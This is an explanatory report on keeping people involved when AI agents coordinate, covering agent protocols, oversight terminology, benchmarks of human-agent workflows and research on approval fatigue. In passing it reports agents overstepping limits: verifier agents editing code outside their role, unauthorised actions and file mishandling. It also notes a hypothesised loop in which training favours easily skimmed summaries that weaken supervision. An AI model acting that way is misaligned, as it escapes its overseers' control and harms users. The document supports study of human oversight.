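# Keeping People Involved When AI Agents Coordinate with One Another

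## What human involvement means when agents work together

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip might search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, sometimes with people among them, that act in the same environment or on the same task. These agents can divide work, trade, bargain and vote on behalf of people, and the results may affect people who had little part in reaching them. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers have all studied how people can keep a say in these arrangements, and each group uses its own terms.

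In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, found no consensus on how to define "agent", only common features such as independent planning and action over several steps. It also distinguished an agent's action-space, which is the tools and transactions open to it, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides when and how to act. An agent that can spend only $50 but chooses freely what to buy has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy.

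Suppose forty tenants are jointly responsible for their building's roof, which leaks. A new one costs $120,000, or $3,000 each if split equally, though the ground-floor tenants would like the top floor to pay more. Each tenant has an agent, and the agents come from several firms. Together, the agents must choose a contractor, divide the cost and vote on the plan.

The building manager also has an agent, which works as an orchestrator. It splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents and collects the results. One agent gathers bids while another checks the roofers' insurance. Each tenant's agent is a delegate, meaning it bargains, votes or speaks for a particular person who is absent. Agent-to-agent coordination happens when agents settle among themselves who does what, on what terms, or what joint decision to make. IMDA lists three common layouts: agents that work one after another,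 a supervising agent with specialists under it, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand off work to each other. The roof project combines the last two layouts.

Agents from different firms need a common format to do any of this, and two open standards supply most of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source, such as the building's accounts. Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Both are in wide use. The AI company Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts both standards, counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), with live use in supply chains, financial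 services and mobile phones.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an A2A exchange between a tenant's agent and a contractor's agent. The contractor's agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to authenticate. The tenant's agent reads the card and sends a message. The contractor's agent then opens a task with an identifier and a state, such as submitted, working, completed or failed. The tenant's agent receives those states and the finished product, but has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, because A2A's designers assumed that the other agent is opaque.

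Neither standard guarantees that a person will be involved. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, there "should" always be a human in the loop who can deny the use of a tool, but in such documents "should" marks a recommendation, not an obligation. The same page lets application developers decide what role the user has. In A2A, agents find one another and hand over tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", as the Agentic AI Foundation puts it. An A2A task can pause in a state called "input required", but the question goes to the agent that sent the task, and that agent's developer decides whether the tenant is told.

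### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in an automated process come from control engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA in which M. J. Pedelty divided such systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. Military writers later added a middle position, "on the loop." Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into all three categories: in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons act under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons act without any human input.

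The same terms apply to the roof example. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete certain steps without a person's input or consent, so no agent signs the contract until its tenant agrees. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In this case, the agents bargain in a shared log, and any tenant can halt them. With everyone out of the loop, the agents sign the contract without oversight, and the tenants learn about the new roof only when work begins.

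These categories are less firm than they look. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because people supervised them so little that they were effectively unsupervised. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, says a person's position depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. People also disagree about how to classify someone who gives an order and then steps back. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers that person out of the loop. A tenant who tells her agent "at most $3,000, and no uninsured firms" and hears nothing more until the work is done would be in the loop on the budget and, by Rasmussen's standard, out of it on everything else.

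DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to drop the loop terms and ask for meaningful human control, which people can exercise at several stages. He objects that the loop terms set no minimum quality for a person's involvement and that they draw attention away from choices people make earlier. The second objection applies fairly strongly to the tenants, because whoever wrote the delegates' default settings shaped the vote before any tenant looked at a bid.

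### Three traditions in one phrase

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the present use of "human in the loop" to three lineages, each requiring something different of the person, which partly explains the confusion over the term.

In aviation, the person's role is to prevent harm. The pilot monitors the automation and takes over when it fails, which requires sustained attention and skills that the pilot rarely gets to practise. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation": the more the automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises, so that a human being has made the decision and can answer for it. The need for speed makes this difficult, and DiNapoli quotes an American general who told the Senate in 2020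 that the armed forces had to move from "in" to "on" the loop in order to act "at the speed of relevance". In machine learning, the person supplies data by labelling examples, rating outputs and correcting mistakes, and developers use the results to train the next version. This role does not require authority over any particular outcome.

When a tenant taps "approve" on a roofing bid, the tap can serve as a safety check, an authorisation and possibly a training example. It works as a safety check only if she understood the bid, and as an authorisation only if she was free to refuse, but almost any tap can be used as training data. A firm can therefore collect thousands of approvals and truthfully say that its product has a human in the loop, without giving its users any protection against mistakes.

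### Observable, predictable, directable

Aviation also responded to its own problem with the concept of human-centred automation, which Billings (1991) set out for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. For years before that, cockpit automation had followed what engineers could build. In a later book, Billings blamed accidents on automation's complexity, opacity, autonomy and the tight coupling between its parts, and proposed a more cooperative relationship between crew and machine. Human-centred design, in the general sense that has grown out of such work, starts from what the people using or affected by a system need, can do and want to keep doing. *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* applies this approach in a prototype where the pilot flies while the automation monitors, ready to step in. In most airliners, the automation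 flies and the pilot monitors.

Research on teams of people and software agents has reduced the idea to three requirements. An agent should be observable, so that others can see its status, knowledge and intentions. It should be predictable, so that others can rely on it when they plan their own actions. It should also be directable, so that others can steer it while it works, and it should be able to make requests of them in turn, as a good teammate does. A tenant's agent meets these requirements if she can see that it has offered $2,800 and why, count on it never to take out a loan when she has told it to avoid debt, and change her mind on Tuesday and have it act on the change before the contract closes on Wednesday.

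Any one of these requirements can fail while the others are met. A complete record of a negotiation that ended overnight makes the agent observable, but it comes too late for anyone to direct the agent. Adding agents makes all of this harder. The tenant may see everything her own agent does and still not know why the contractor's agent raised its price, because A2A hides that agent's reasoning by design. She also can't predict how forty agents will behave when they respond to one another just from knowing how one behaves. IMDA warns that agents working together can compete or coordinate in unintended ways, and that one agent's mistake can spread as others build on its output.

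### The Human Agency Scale

How much a person does is separate from how well the design supports their involvement. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, whose five levels describe how much human involvement a task needs. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) relabelled the levels A1 to A5 and used them as settings for working systems. They found that equal partnership produced better results than full automation, but that giving people still more authority sometimes made results worse.

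| Level | What the person does | The roof, for one tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A1, full automation | Nothing; the agent completes the task | The agent picks a bid, votes and pays |
| A2, minimal human input | Answers at a few key points | The agent asks once, before it votes |
| A3, equal partnership | Works back and forth with the agent | Tenant and agent compare bids and revise the offer together |
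| A4, agent-assisted | Leads, with substantial input | The tenant bargains with roofers; the agent drafts the replies |
| A5, human-driven | Stays involved throughout | The tenant argues the case at a meeting; the agent checks a figure on request |

Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not inherently better, since different tasks suit different levels. The scale is also limited for coordination because it describes one person and one task, while the forty tenants may be at different levels. A tenant at A5, the highest level, who reads every bid and writes her own replies, may find that thirty-nine agents at A1 reached a deal while she was at work, leaving her almost no influence over the roof.

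### Five ways to lose one's say

Sometimes nobody asks the tenants what they think. The manager tells the orchestrator to replace the roof at the lowest price, and the orchestrator assigns the parts of the job with no step for consulting tenants. This can happen without anyone deciding to leave them out. Wu and colleagues observe that existing frameworks typically treat people as outside supervisors who approve or correct at a late stage, so tenants have no role unless a designer writes one into the workflow.

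Even if someone does ask the tenant, he may no longer be able to judge the request. He has approved twenty-nine requests about the roof this month, and the thirtieth, which commits him to a ten-year maintenance contract, looks the same as the others. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. He may also have lost the skill to judge, if he has not compared builders' estimates since his agent took over such chores.

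An alert and capable tenant may still be unable to follow the exchange. Suppose she wants to know why the cheapest roofer dropped out. Forty delegates messaging in pairs can hold 780 separate conversations, and the answer may be in any of them or in the hidden reasoning of the roofer's agent. Mitchell and colleagues note that even with a single system, it can be impossible in practice to answer a question as simple as why an agent changed its plan.

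Agents can also pass a person over when they choose whom to deal with. Ghumare explains that an agent decides where to send work by reading the skills listed on each agent card. A good local roofer who has a telephone but no agent card is never considered. In the building, the one tenant who answers by letter is slow to deal with, and delegates who need twenty-one votes can get them faster from others.

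Finally, an agent may represent a tenant who does not check it. The agent infers from his old purchases that he likes quality and votes for the expensive slate. He has since retired and would have voted for a patch, but the count lists him as in favour of the slate.

Several of these cases only look like participation. The man with thirty approvals, the woman with full access to the log and the pensioner whose delegate voted would all count as involved in any tally of clicks, permissions or ballots. Such a tally can show that nobody asked the tenants, but not much else.

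### Exclusion and willing delegation

A person is excluded when a coordinated decision affects them and they have no effective say in it, whether or not anyone intended this. Someone who does nothing is not necessarily excluded. One tenant may ignore the roof because she has delegated the matter to her agent, after reading what it will decide, setting a ceiling on her share and keeping the power to take the matter back until the contract closes. Her neighbour may ignore it because the manager enrolled him by default and never told him, so he had no chance to delegate.

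People have good reasons to hand coordination over to agents, since most of it is dull. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers about tasks from their own jobs, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer favoured letting an agent do the whole task. Of the favourable or neutral answers, 69% gave freeing up time for more valuable work as a reason. But in 45.2% of the occupations, the most commonly desired level of human involvement was equal partnership with the agent. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites similar findings from smaller workshops by Woodruff and colleagues, in which 54 knowledge workers often expected AI to do menial work under human review and worried about losing their skills.

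The other tenants also have an interest in delegation. Suppose that every step needs an answer from all forty, and that each person has a 95% chance of answering within a day, independently of the rest. The chance that all forty answer within a day is 0.95 to the fortieth power, or about 13%. The roof would go on leaking while the agents waited for the remaining answers. IMDA likewise calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Asking people fewer questions also leaves them more attention for the important ones.

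The survey's findings do not extend to the roof decision, however. Workers were judging their own familiar tasks, and an average can favour automation even when some respondents object. The roof decision binds forty households, so a tenant who delegates her vote also changes what her neighbours can get. Her agent can also go beyond what she agreed to, for example if she trusted it with a $3,000 share and it begins to commit her to loans and maintenance contracts. Unless she finds out in time to object, she is then in the same position as the neighbour whom nobody told.

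## Designing workflows in which people have a defined role

Most software for building multi-agent systems lets a developer add people once everything else is in place. Common options are an interrupt, which lets a person stop a running agent; an approval gate, where an agent must wait until a person allows its next action; and a review of the finished work. In the roof project, a gate just before the contract would show each tenant the roofer, the total price and her share, with buttons to accept or refuse. By then the agents have decided which roofers to invite, how much a longer guarantee is worth and whether the top floor pays more. A tenant who objects to one of these choices can only accept or reject the whole package.

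A developer can instead give people a part in the work from the start. One tenant could be responsible for the cost split, with access to every bid and the authority to reject a proposal. The orchestrator would have to send her any questions about money. Another tenant, a retired builder, could get the questions about materials. The agents would still do most of the work, but both tenants would hear about the choices while there was time to change them.

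### People and agents in one graph

Wu and colleagues built a framework for workflows in which people have defined roles around a "human-agent system" (HAS) graph. The nodes of the graph are people and agents, and each node lists its responsibilities, the tools it may use and the information it can see. Each link between nodes has a direction and a type, which determines whether one participant may message another, delegate to it, supervise it, hand work over to it or intervene in its work. When an agent needs a decision about money, the software follows the links to the person responsible for money. Without these links, the question would go to a general "human input" box, and whoever was at the keyboard would answer it.

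People in the graph affect the work through three channels. Clarification supplies information an agent needs before it commits to something. Feedback evaluates or corrects an existing plan, draft or result. Control determines whether an action goes ahead, how, and who carries it out. Either side can start an exchange, so a person can veto an action that no agent asked her about. Wu and colleagues sort exchanges by their effect on the task because the wording can mislead. "Do not send that message" is control if it blocks a message about to go out. When an agent asks a person which account to use, the exchange is clarification, but when it asks her to log in, the exchange is control because she then performs the action herself.

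Roles also need enforcement. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing a task, usually a software repair, among three agents: a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that edits the files and a verifier that passes or fails the result. In one version, only instructions separated the roles, and the agents shared their tools and message history. In the other, the operating system blocked each agent from files outside its role. The teams succeeded about equally often, 42.7% of the time with instructions alone and 40.5% with enforcement. But verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 72 times with enforcement, compared with 256 times without it. Similarly, if a person's role exists only in a prompt, an agent might do her part before she gets to it, and the final result might look no different.

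Agents also need a way to stop and consult the person. In Wu and colleagues' framework, an agent calls a clarification, feedback or control function like any other tool, and the call pauses the agent. The software checks whether the design allows the request and whether the agent has reached its question limit, then follows the links to the right person. The person's answer goes into the agent's memory and the record of the run, and the agent resumes.

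The two open standards cover part of this process. A2A has an "input required" state, and MCP added a feature called elicitation in the June 2025 version of its specification. Elicitation lets a server, the program that provides a tool, request missing information from the user partway through a task. The user's application displays the question, and she can answer, decline or dismiss it. Both mechanisms can get a question to whoever is using an application, but the developer still has to work out which of forty tenants should get a question about the guarantee.

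### One flight change at three levels

To test the framework, Wu and colleagues created HAS-Bench, a set of 397 tasks in six domains: retail, telecoms and airline customer service, coding, research and bargaining. One of the airline tasks shows how the levels of human involvement differ. A customer wants to move a reservation to the cheapest flight on the following day, but doesn't mention at first that she wants economy.

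At A1, full automation, the agent looks up the reservation, keeps the traveller in business class and changes the booking without asking her any questions or getting her permission. At A3, equal partnership, it asks about the cabin and flights, shows her what it has found and gets her authorisation before changing anything, doing each of these once. At A4, where the person leads, there are seven exchanges: three clarifications, two rounds of feedback and two authorisations. The new booking is correct at both A3 and A4, but the conversation at A4 takes 50% more turns.

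Wu and colleagues ran five language models on the whole set: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Moving from A1 to A3 raised the share of tasks completed by 8.4 percentage points on average, and raised a partial-credit score by 11.5 points. Among the 35 tasks where an action needed permission, the share with no unauthorised action rose by 26.9 percentage points.

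The largest gains came from GPT-4.1 on the 30 research tasks. With a person involved, it completed 17 of the 26 tasks it had failed alone (65.4%), and its partial-credit score rose by 36.7 points. Averaged over all six domains, it recovered 28.1% of its failures. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the five models, hardly improved. It received plenty of human input on coding tasks but produced relevant output on only 36% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 made little use of the person on research tasks, submitted its own proposals and completed none of them. The airline results were also weaker than the flight example suggests. GPT-4.1 completed five of the 31 airline tasks alone and only three at A3, though its partial-credit score improved.

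More human authority brought smaller and less reliable gains. When Wu and colleagues tried A4 with GPT-4.1, completion rose from 52.2% to 63.5% on coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% on research. But A4 solved 27 tasks that A3 had missed and failed 13 that A3 had solved. In research, the gains and losses were nearly equal, at eight and seven. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to human input that came too early or distracted the agent. However, A4 in this experiment mainly meant that a simulated person volunteered a fixed piece of information at a fixed turn. The losses are therefore evidence against badly timed input, and only weak evidence about the effects of giving people more power to decide.

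Wu and colleagues also switched the channels on and off separately, again with GPT-4.1. The first five rows of the table show the percentage of tasks that the agent failed alone and completed with help. The last row shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent took no unauthorised action.

| What the task needs from a person | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
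| Facts the agent cannot see | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Requirements nobody has stated | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Several people's wishes to reconcile | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Repeated checks on drafts | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A goal that changes midway | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| Permission for risky actions | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |

Clarification worked best when the agent lacked information, and feedback worked best when several people's wishes had to fit together, as with the tenants. In five of the six rows, one channel alone did better than all three together. Some of these differences are tiny, such as the one between 100% and 97% in the last row, which is a single task. It is still fairly clear that asking people more questions of every kind is a poor general strategy, and that discussion cannot replace a firm stop before a risky action.

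GPT-4.1 played the people in these experiments and, by default, also acted as the judge. Simulated users let researchers repeat a task many times and change only the channel or the person's manner. When Wu and colleagues gave the simulated person different styles of interaction, completion varied by 63 points in bargaining but by less than seven in the three customer service domains. However, a simulated user is always available, has the missing facts to hand and has not already approved twenty-nine requests this month. The 100% score for control shows that the software held back every risky action until it had an approval, but not that a real person would have approved the right ones.

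### What people did in their roles

Kim and colleagues put people into the TeamBench roles in a pilot study with 18 participants and 40 sessions. Some participants did the whole task alone, some acted as the verifier for an AI planner and an AI executor, and others worked in teams of three, with one person in each role. Kim and colleagues later re-ran the grading program on everyone's final files.

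| | One person alone | Person verifying two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median recorded actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions where the person declared a pass | Not recorded | 16 | 11 |
| Average share of checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |

People who worked with agents mostly approved the result and submitted it. They declared a pass in 16 of 17 sessions, but only four sessions passed every check. The number that passed may be higher, because the re-run could not fully reproduce one of the tests. Human teams put in far more effort, yet their verifiers accepted all eleven results, none of which passed every check. The table does not support a ranking of the three arrangements, because the groups worked on different tasks and the teams had mostly hard ones. It does show that a clearly defined role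 does not guarantee that the person will examine anything, especially when the role begins after the work is finished.

Dividing the roles also created extra work for the teams. In 14 of 32 surveys, team members said that information gaps between roles had affected the outcome. Only time pressure was named more often, in 17. The executor never saw the full requirements and depended on the planner to pass them on. A tenant in charge of the cost split would have the same problem if she could see the prices but not the roofers' conditions.

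In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message from three sessions at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The sessions totalled more than 50 active hours. One scientist directed a lead agent and several specialist agents: one ran the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where on the sample to measure next and one drew live plots. The scientist could also speak to any specialist directly. Work of this kind typically takes three experts. Basic set-up at this instrument used to take about six hours, but one person working with the agents did it in about two.

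An auditing agent then traced ideas, decisions and corrections to whoever had made them. The scientist produced less than 1% of the text but made 31–38% of the decisions, depending on the session. Of the decisions one participant made about another's idea, the scientist made 51–55%. Between 48% and 61% of the scientist's ideas led to a change in the code, compared with 36–45% of the lead agent's.

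The scientist and the agents also caught different mistakes. At one point the lead agent confirmed a setting that should have allowed measurements 0.01 mm apart. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and the specialist found and fixed the fault. The agents caught mistakes by the scientist, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. Across the sessions, 59–68% of corrections involved at least two participants.

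The audit covered one scientist at one instrument and no session in which the agents worked alone, so it cannot measure how much the scientist improved the results. The tracing is also imperfect, since a human annotator who checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events confirmed 62–86% of them. Still, unlike TeamBench's lone verifiers, the scientist set the goals, saw results as they came in and could question the agent responsible for each part. Designers can build these conditions into a workflow, but they can't supply the scientist's expertise or personal stake in the experiment, which may have mattered just as much.

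### Editing the plan together

The scientist steered the agents mainly by talking to them. People can also steer by changing the orchestrator's plan directly. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach with a prototype that displays the plan as a diagram. Each box contains a subtask and the name of the agent responsible for it, and arrows show which results feed into which later subtasks.

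He and colleagues describe each change to the plan by its mode, scope and level. Mode is whether the person edits the diagram herself or tells the planner in words what to change. Scope is whether the change concerns the whole plan or a part she has selected. Level separates small edits, such as deleting a box, from larger operations, such as merging several boxes into one. Suppose the current plan is P₀ and she comments on a selected part of it, S₀. The new plan is then

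P′ = planner(S₀, comment) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀)

The planner rewrites S₀, and the software joins the result (the ⊕ sign) to everything outside S₀, which stays as it was.

Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory used the prototype to repair faulty plans. Each worked on four questions with a basic version, which offered comments on the whole plan and small edits, and four with a full version that added comments on a selected part and the larger operations. He and colleagues expected the full version to produce better plans, but those from the basic version were slightly better. The additional tools did save effort. Comments on a selected part took fewer rounds of conversation, and merging or splitting boxes was less tiring than doing it by hand. Most participants mixed methods, asking for broad changes in words, then fixing details themselves. They compared commenting on the whole plan to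 "rolling a dice", because the planner might spoil something that already worked.

A second experiment, without human participants, did not support that fear. He and colleagues built 200 correct plans, made 1,150 broken versions and had a language model repair each one from a written instruction. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left 97–100% of the boxes outside the target area unchanged. He and colleagues also ran the repaired plans for the arithmetic questions. Rewriting the whole plan led to the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% for rewriting only the selected part. The gap was especially wide when a subtask was missing, at 86% against 13%. In the targeted version, the model saw only the selected part and its inputs and outputs, so it had little chance of making the repair fit the rest of the plan. Showing the model the full plan raised the targeted version's accuracy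 to 65.7%.

Pointing at the one thing to change is therefore not always the safest choice for a user. But the benchmark's instructions for whole-plan rewriting named the exact boxes to change, and people's own comments are often less precise, so the participants may have been right to worry.

He and colleagues also describe tools that let people intervene in other parts of the process. Magentic-UI lets them add, edit and remove steps in a plan structured as a simple list. AGDebugger lets them send messages into the conversation between agents or edit messages that agents, including the orchestrator, have sent.

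### Instructions that last

Many orchestrators revise their plans repeatedly as results come in, and a person's instruction has to stay in effect through each revision. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why an ordinary written message may not. The planner may misunderstand which part of the work the message covers or how long it applies. Even if the planner understands it, the message can lose influence as newer material accumulates. The paper proposes the typed override, an instruction that a person enters through a form with fixed fields.

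There are three types of override. A constraint sets a limit, such as "no loans" in the roof project, and lasts until the person lifts it or the job ends. A priority makes a task more urgent, such as fixing the leak above a child's bedroom, and expires when that task is finished. A strategy guides how the agents coordinate, for example by having them negotiate with one roofer at a time, and lasts for a set number of planning rounds or the whole project. When overrides conflict, constraints outrank priorities and priorities outrank strategies. A newer override replaces an older one of the same type on the same subject.

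The software rejects an incomplete or invalid form before it reaches the planner. It then places all current overrides at the top of the planner's prompt in every round. The planner can read them but cannot add, alter or delete any. Tran and colleagues built this on MCP by reversing its usual direction, so that the person makes the tool call and the result goes to the planner. MCP's elicitation feature is unsuitable because it only lets a person respond to a server's request.

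Tran and colleagues tested nine language models on eight problems in which simulated robots had to divide up tasks. The success rate rose in 18 of the 71 usable comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. GPT-OSS-20B went from 0% to 100% on a problem that required robots to spread out, while ASI1 went from 100% to 0% on one that required them to team up in a certain order. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted whether it would benefit.

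These results are weaker evidence for typed overrides than they appear. The models in the comparison condition received no instruction, so the experiment cannot show that a typed override works better than an instruction written as a plain sentence. The override was also in place before the first round of planning, so the experiment did not test a correction in the middle of a run, which is the case the design is meant for. The design does keep the planner from changing the instruction, but a planner that reads "no loans" at the top of every prompt can still ignore it or plan badly around it.

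### What people want to keep

All of these designs require deciding which tasks a person should have a role in. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 hypothetical tasks in nine areas of life, with each person judging one task per area. On a scale from 0 (the AI does none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. Respondents chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16%. They trusted a human worker and a human-AI team about equally, and an AI agent alone somewhat less.

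People wanted to delegate more if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted to delegate less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. After accounting for other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that how much collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict how much of the task they wanted the AI to do. Someone can want an agent to do nearly all the work and still want to be involved throughout. A single setting from A1 to A5 cannot express how much an agent does, how closely the user takes part, who leads and who has the final say, so Wheeler and colleagues recommend letting users set each of these separately.

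The respondents were mostly frequent users of AI, and they were imagining these agents, not using them. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Of the usable answers, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration and 48.0% asked for the agent to do the task itself, with about a quarter asking for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues present this kind of limited autonomy as a common preference, but only 8.8% of answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision. Some people may have taken that for granted, since the question was about how the AI should work and did not directly ask who should decide. A designer who adds an approval step only when users ask for one would leave most of these respondents without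 it, probably including some who assumed it would be there.

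## Why people who approve agents' actions stop checking them

An approval step protects people only while they keep examining what they approve. In the TeamBench pilot, people who verified the work of two agents approved nearly all of it, even though they were new to the job. People who approve agents' requests every day have further reasons to look less closely, and psychologists described most of those reasons decades before language models existed.

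### The operator's problem in 1983

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer controls the process and a person monitors it, ready to take over. Designers often saw the operator as unreliable, so they automated every task they could. The operator still had to do the tasks the designers could not automate and catch the computer's failures. Bainbridge argued that automation itself made those failures harder to catch.

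Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, but after years of watching an automated plant, the same operator may overshoot and have to keep correcting, as a novice does. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal work does. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

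The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, engineers install the computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A tenant is in a similar position if her agent reads forty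 pages of contract terms in seconds and then asks her to confirm that they are fine.

### From routine requests to lost skill

Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They note that agents ask for permission often and that most of the requests are routine. According to dual-process theory, people make some decisions quickly and automatically and others slowly and analytically. Routine decisions favour quick thinking, and people do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task, which leads to approval fatigue.

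Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Approval requests invite both errors because they normally present a single proposed action for approval.

Meanwhile the person loses situation awareness, her perception and understanding of what is going on. Because she no longer does the work herself, she may not know which plan the agent is following, what it has already changed or why this request has come now. Without that knowledge, she may miss a mistake even if she checks the request carefully.

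Approvers also lose skill, though this takes longer. People who stop doing a task get less practice at finding evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing when something looks odd. People who start out with agents may never learn to do these things. The approver is then less able to judge the next request, so she has more reason to rely on the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use approvals and other user behaviour to evaluate agents and sometimes to train them. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries and unintentionally make the next version harder to supervise.

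The evidence for quick approval and poor checking is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. For the first two, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on coding agents, in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. For loss of skill, they rely mainly on evidence from older automation, research into other uses of AI and people's own accounts. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but it did not test whether someone who has supervised agents for a year can still do the work alone. The feedback loop, which they call "potential", is still a hypothesis.

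One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This shows that supervising agents is harder than searching, but not that people cannot learn to do it.

### What people miss

Direct tests with agents support the early steps. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without much checking. Some had done so deliberately because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One said of the AI, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realized only afterwards that they had barely checked. A participant who discovered that an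 AI had cited an article that didn't exist said the failure "snapped me out of it".

Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that failed the checks that ran before the code could be accepted, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many had done some checking of their own, but it was generic and produced no evidence that could have exposed the fault. Some found such evidence and misread it. A system that only recorded whether users had inspected the code would not have detected the problem.

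Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test, a study of approval itself in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. That doesn't explain the decline within sessions as easily, since the conditions were the same from the start.

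A high approval rate in ordinary use does not by itself show that people have stopped checking, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The two figures come from different times, users and versions of the product, so the increase does not show that fatigue grew. The test with dangerous commands is better evidence because reviewers should have rejected every command.

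Reports of damage suggest that approvals fail in two ways. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and identifies user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make a decision. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows the script to do anything its author wrote into it. Paying closer attention to the prompt would not have helped much in such cases.

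### How many agents one person can serve

Research on teams of robots offers a way to estimate when requests will outrun a person's attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), used "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can control at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, expressed it as

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

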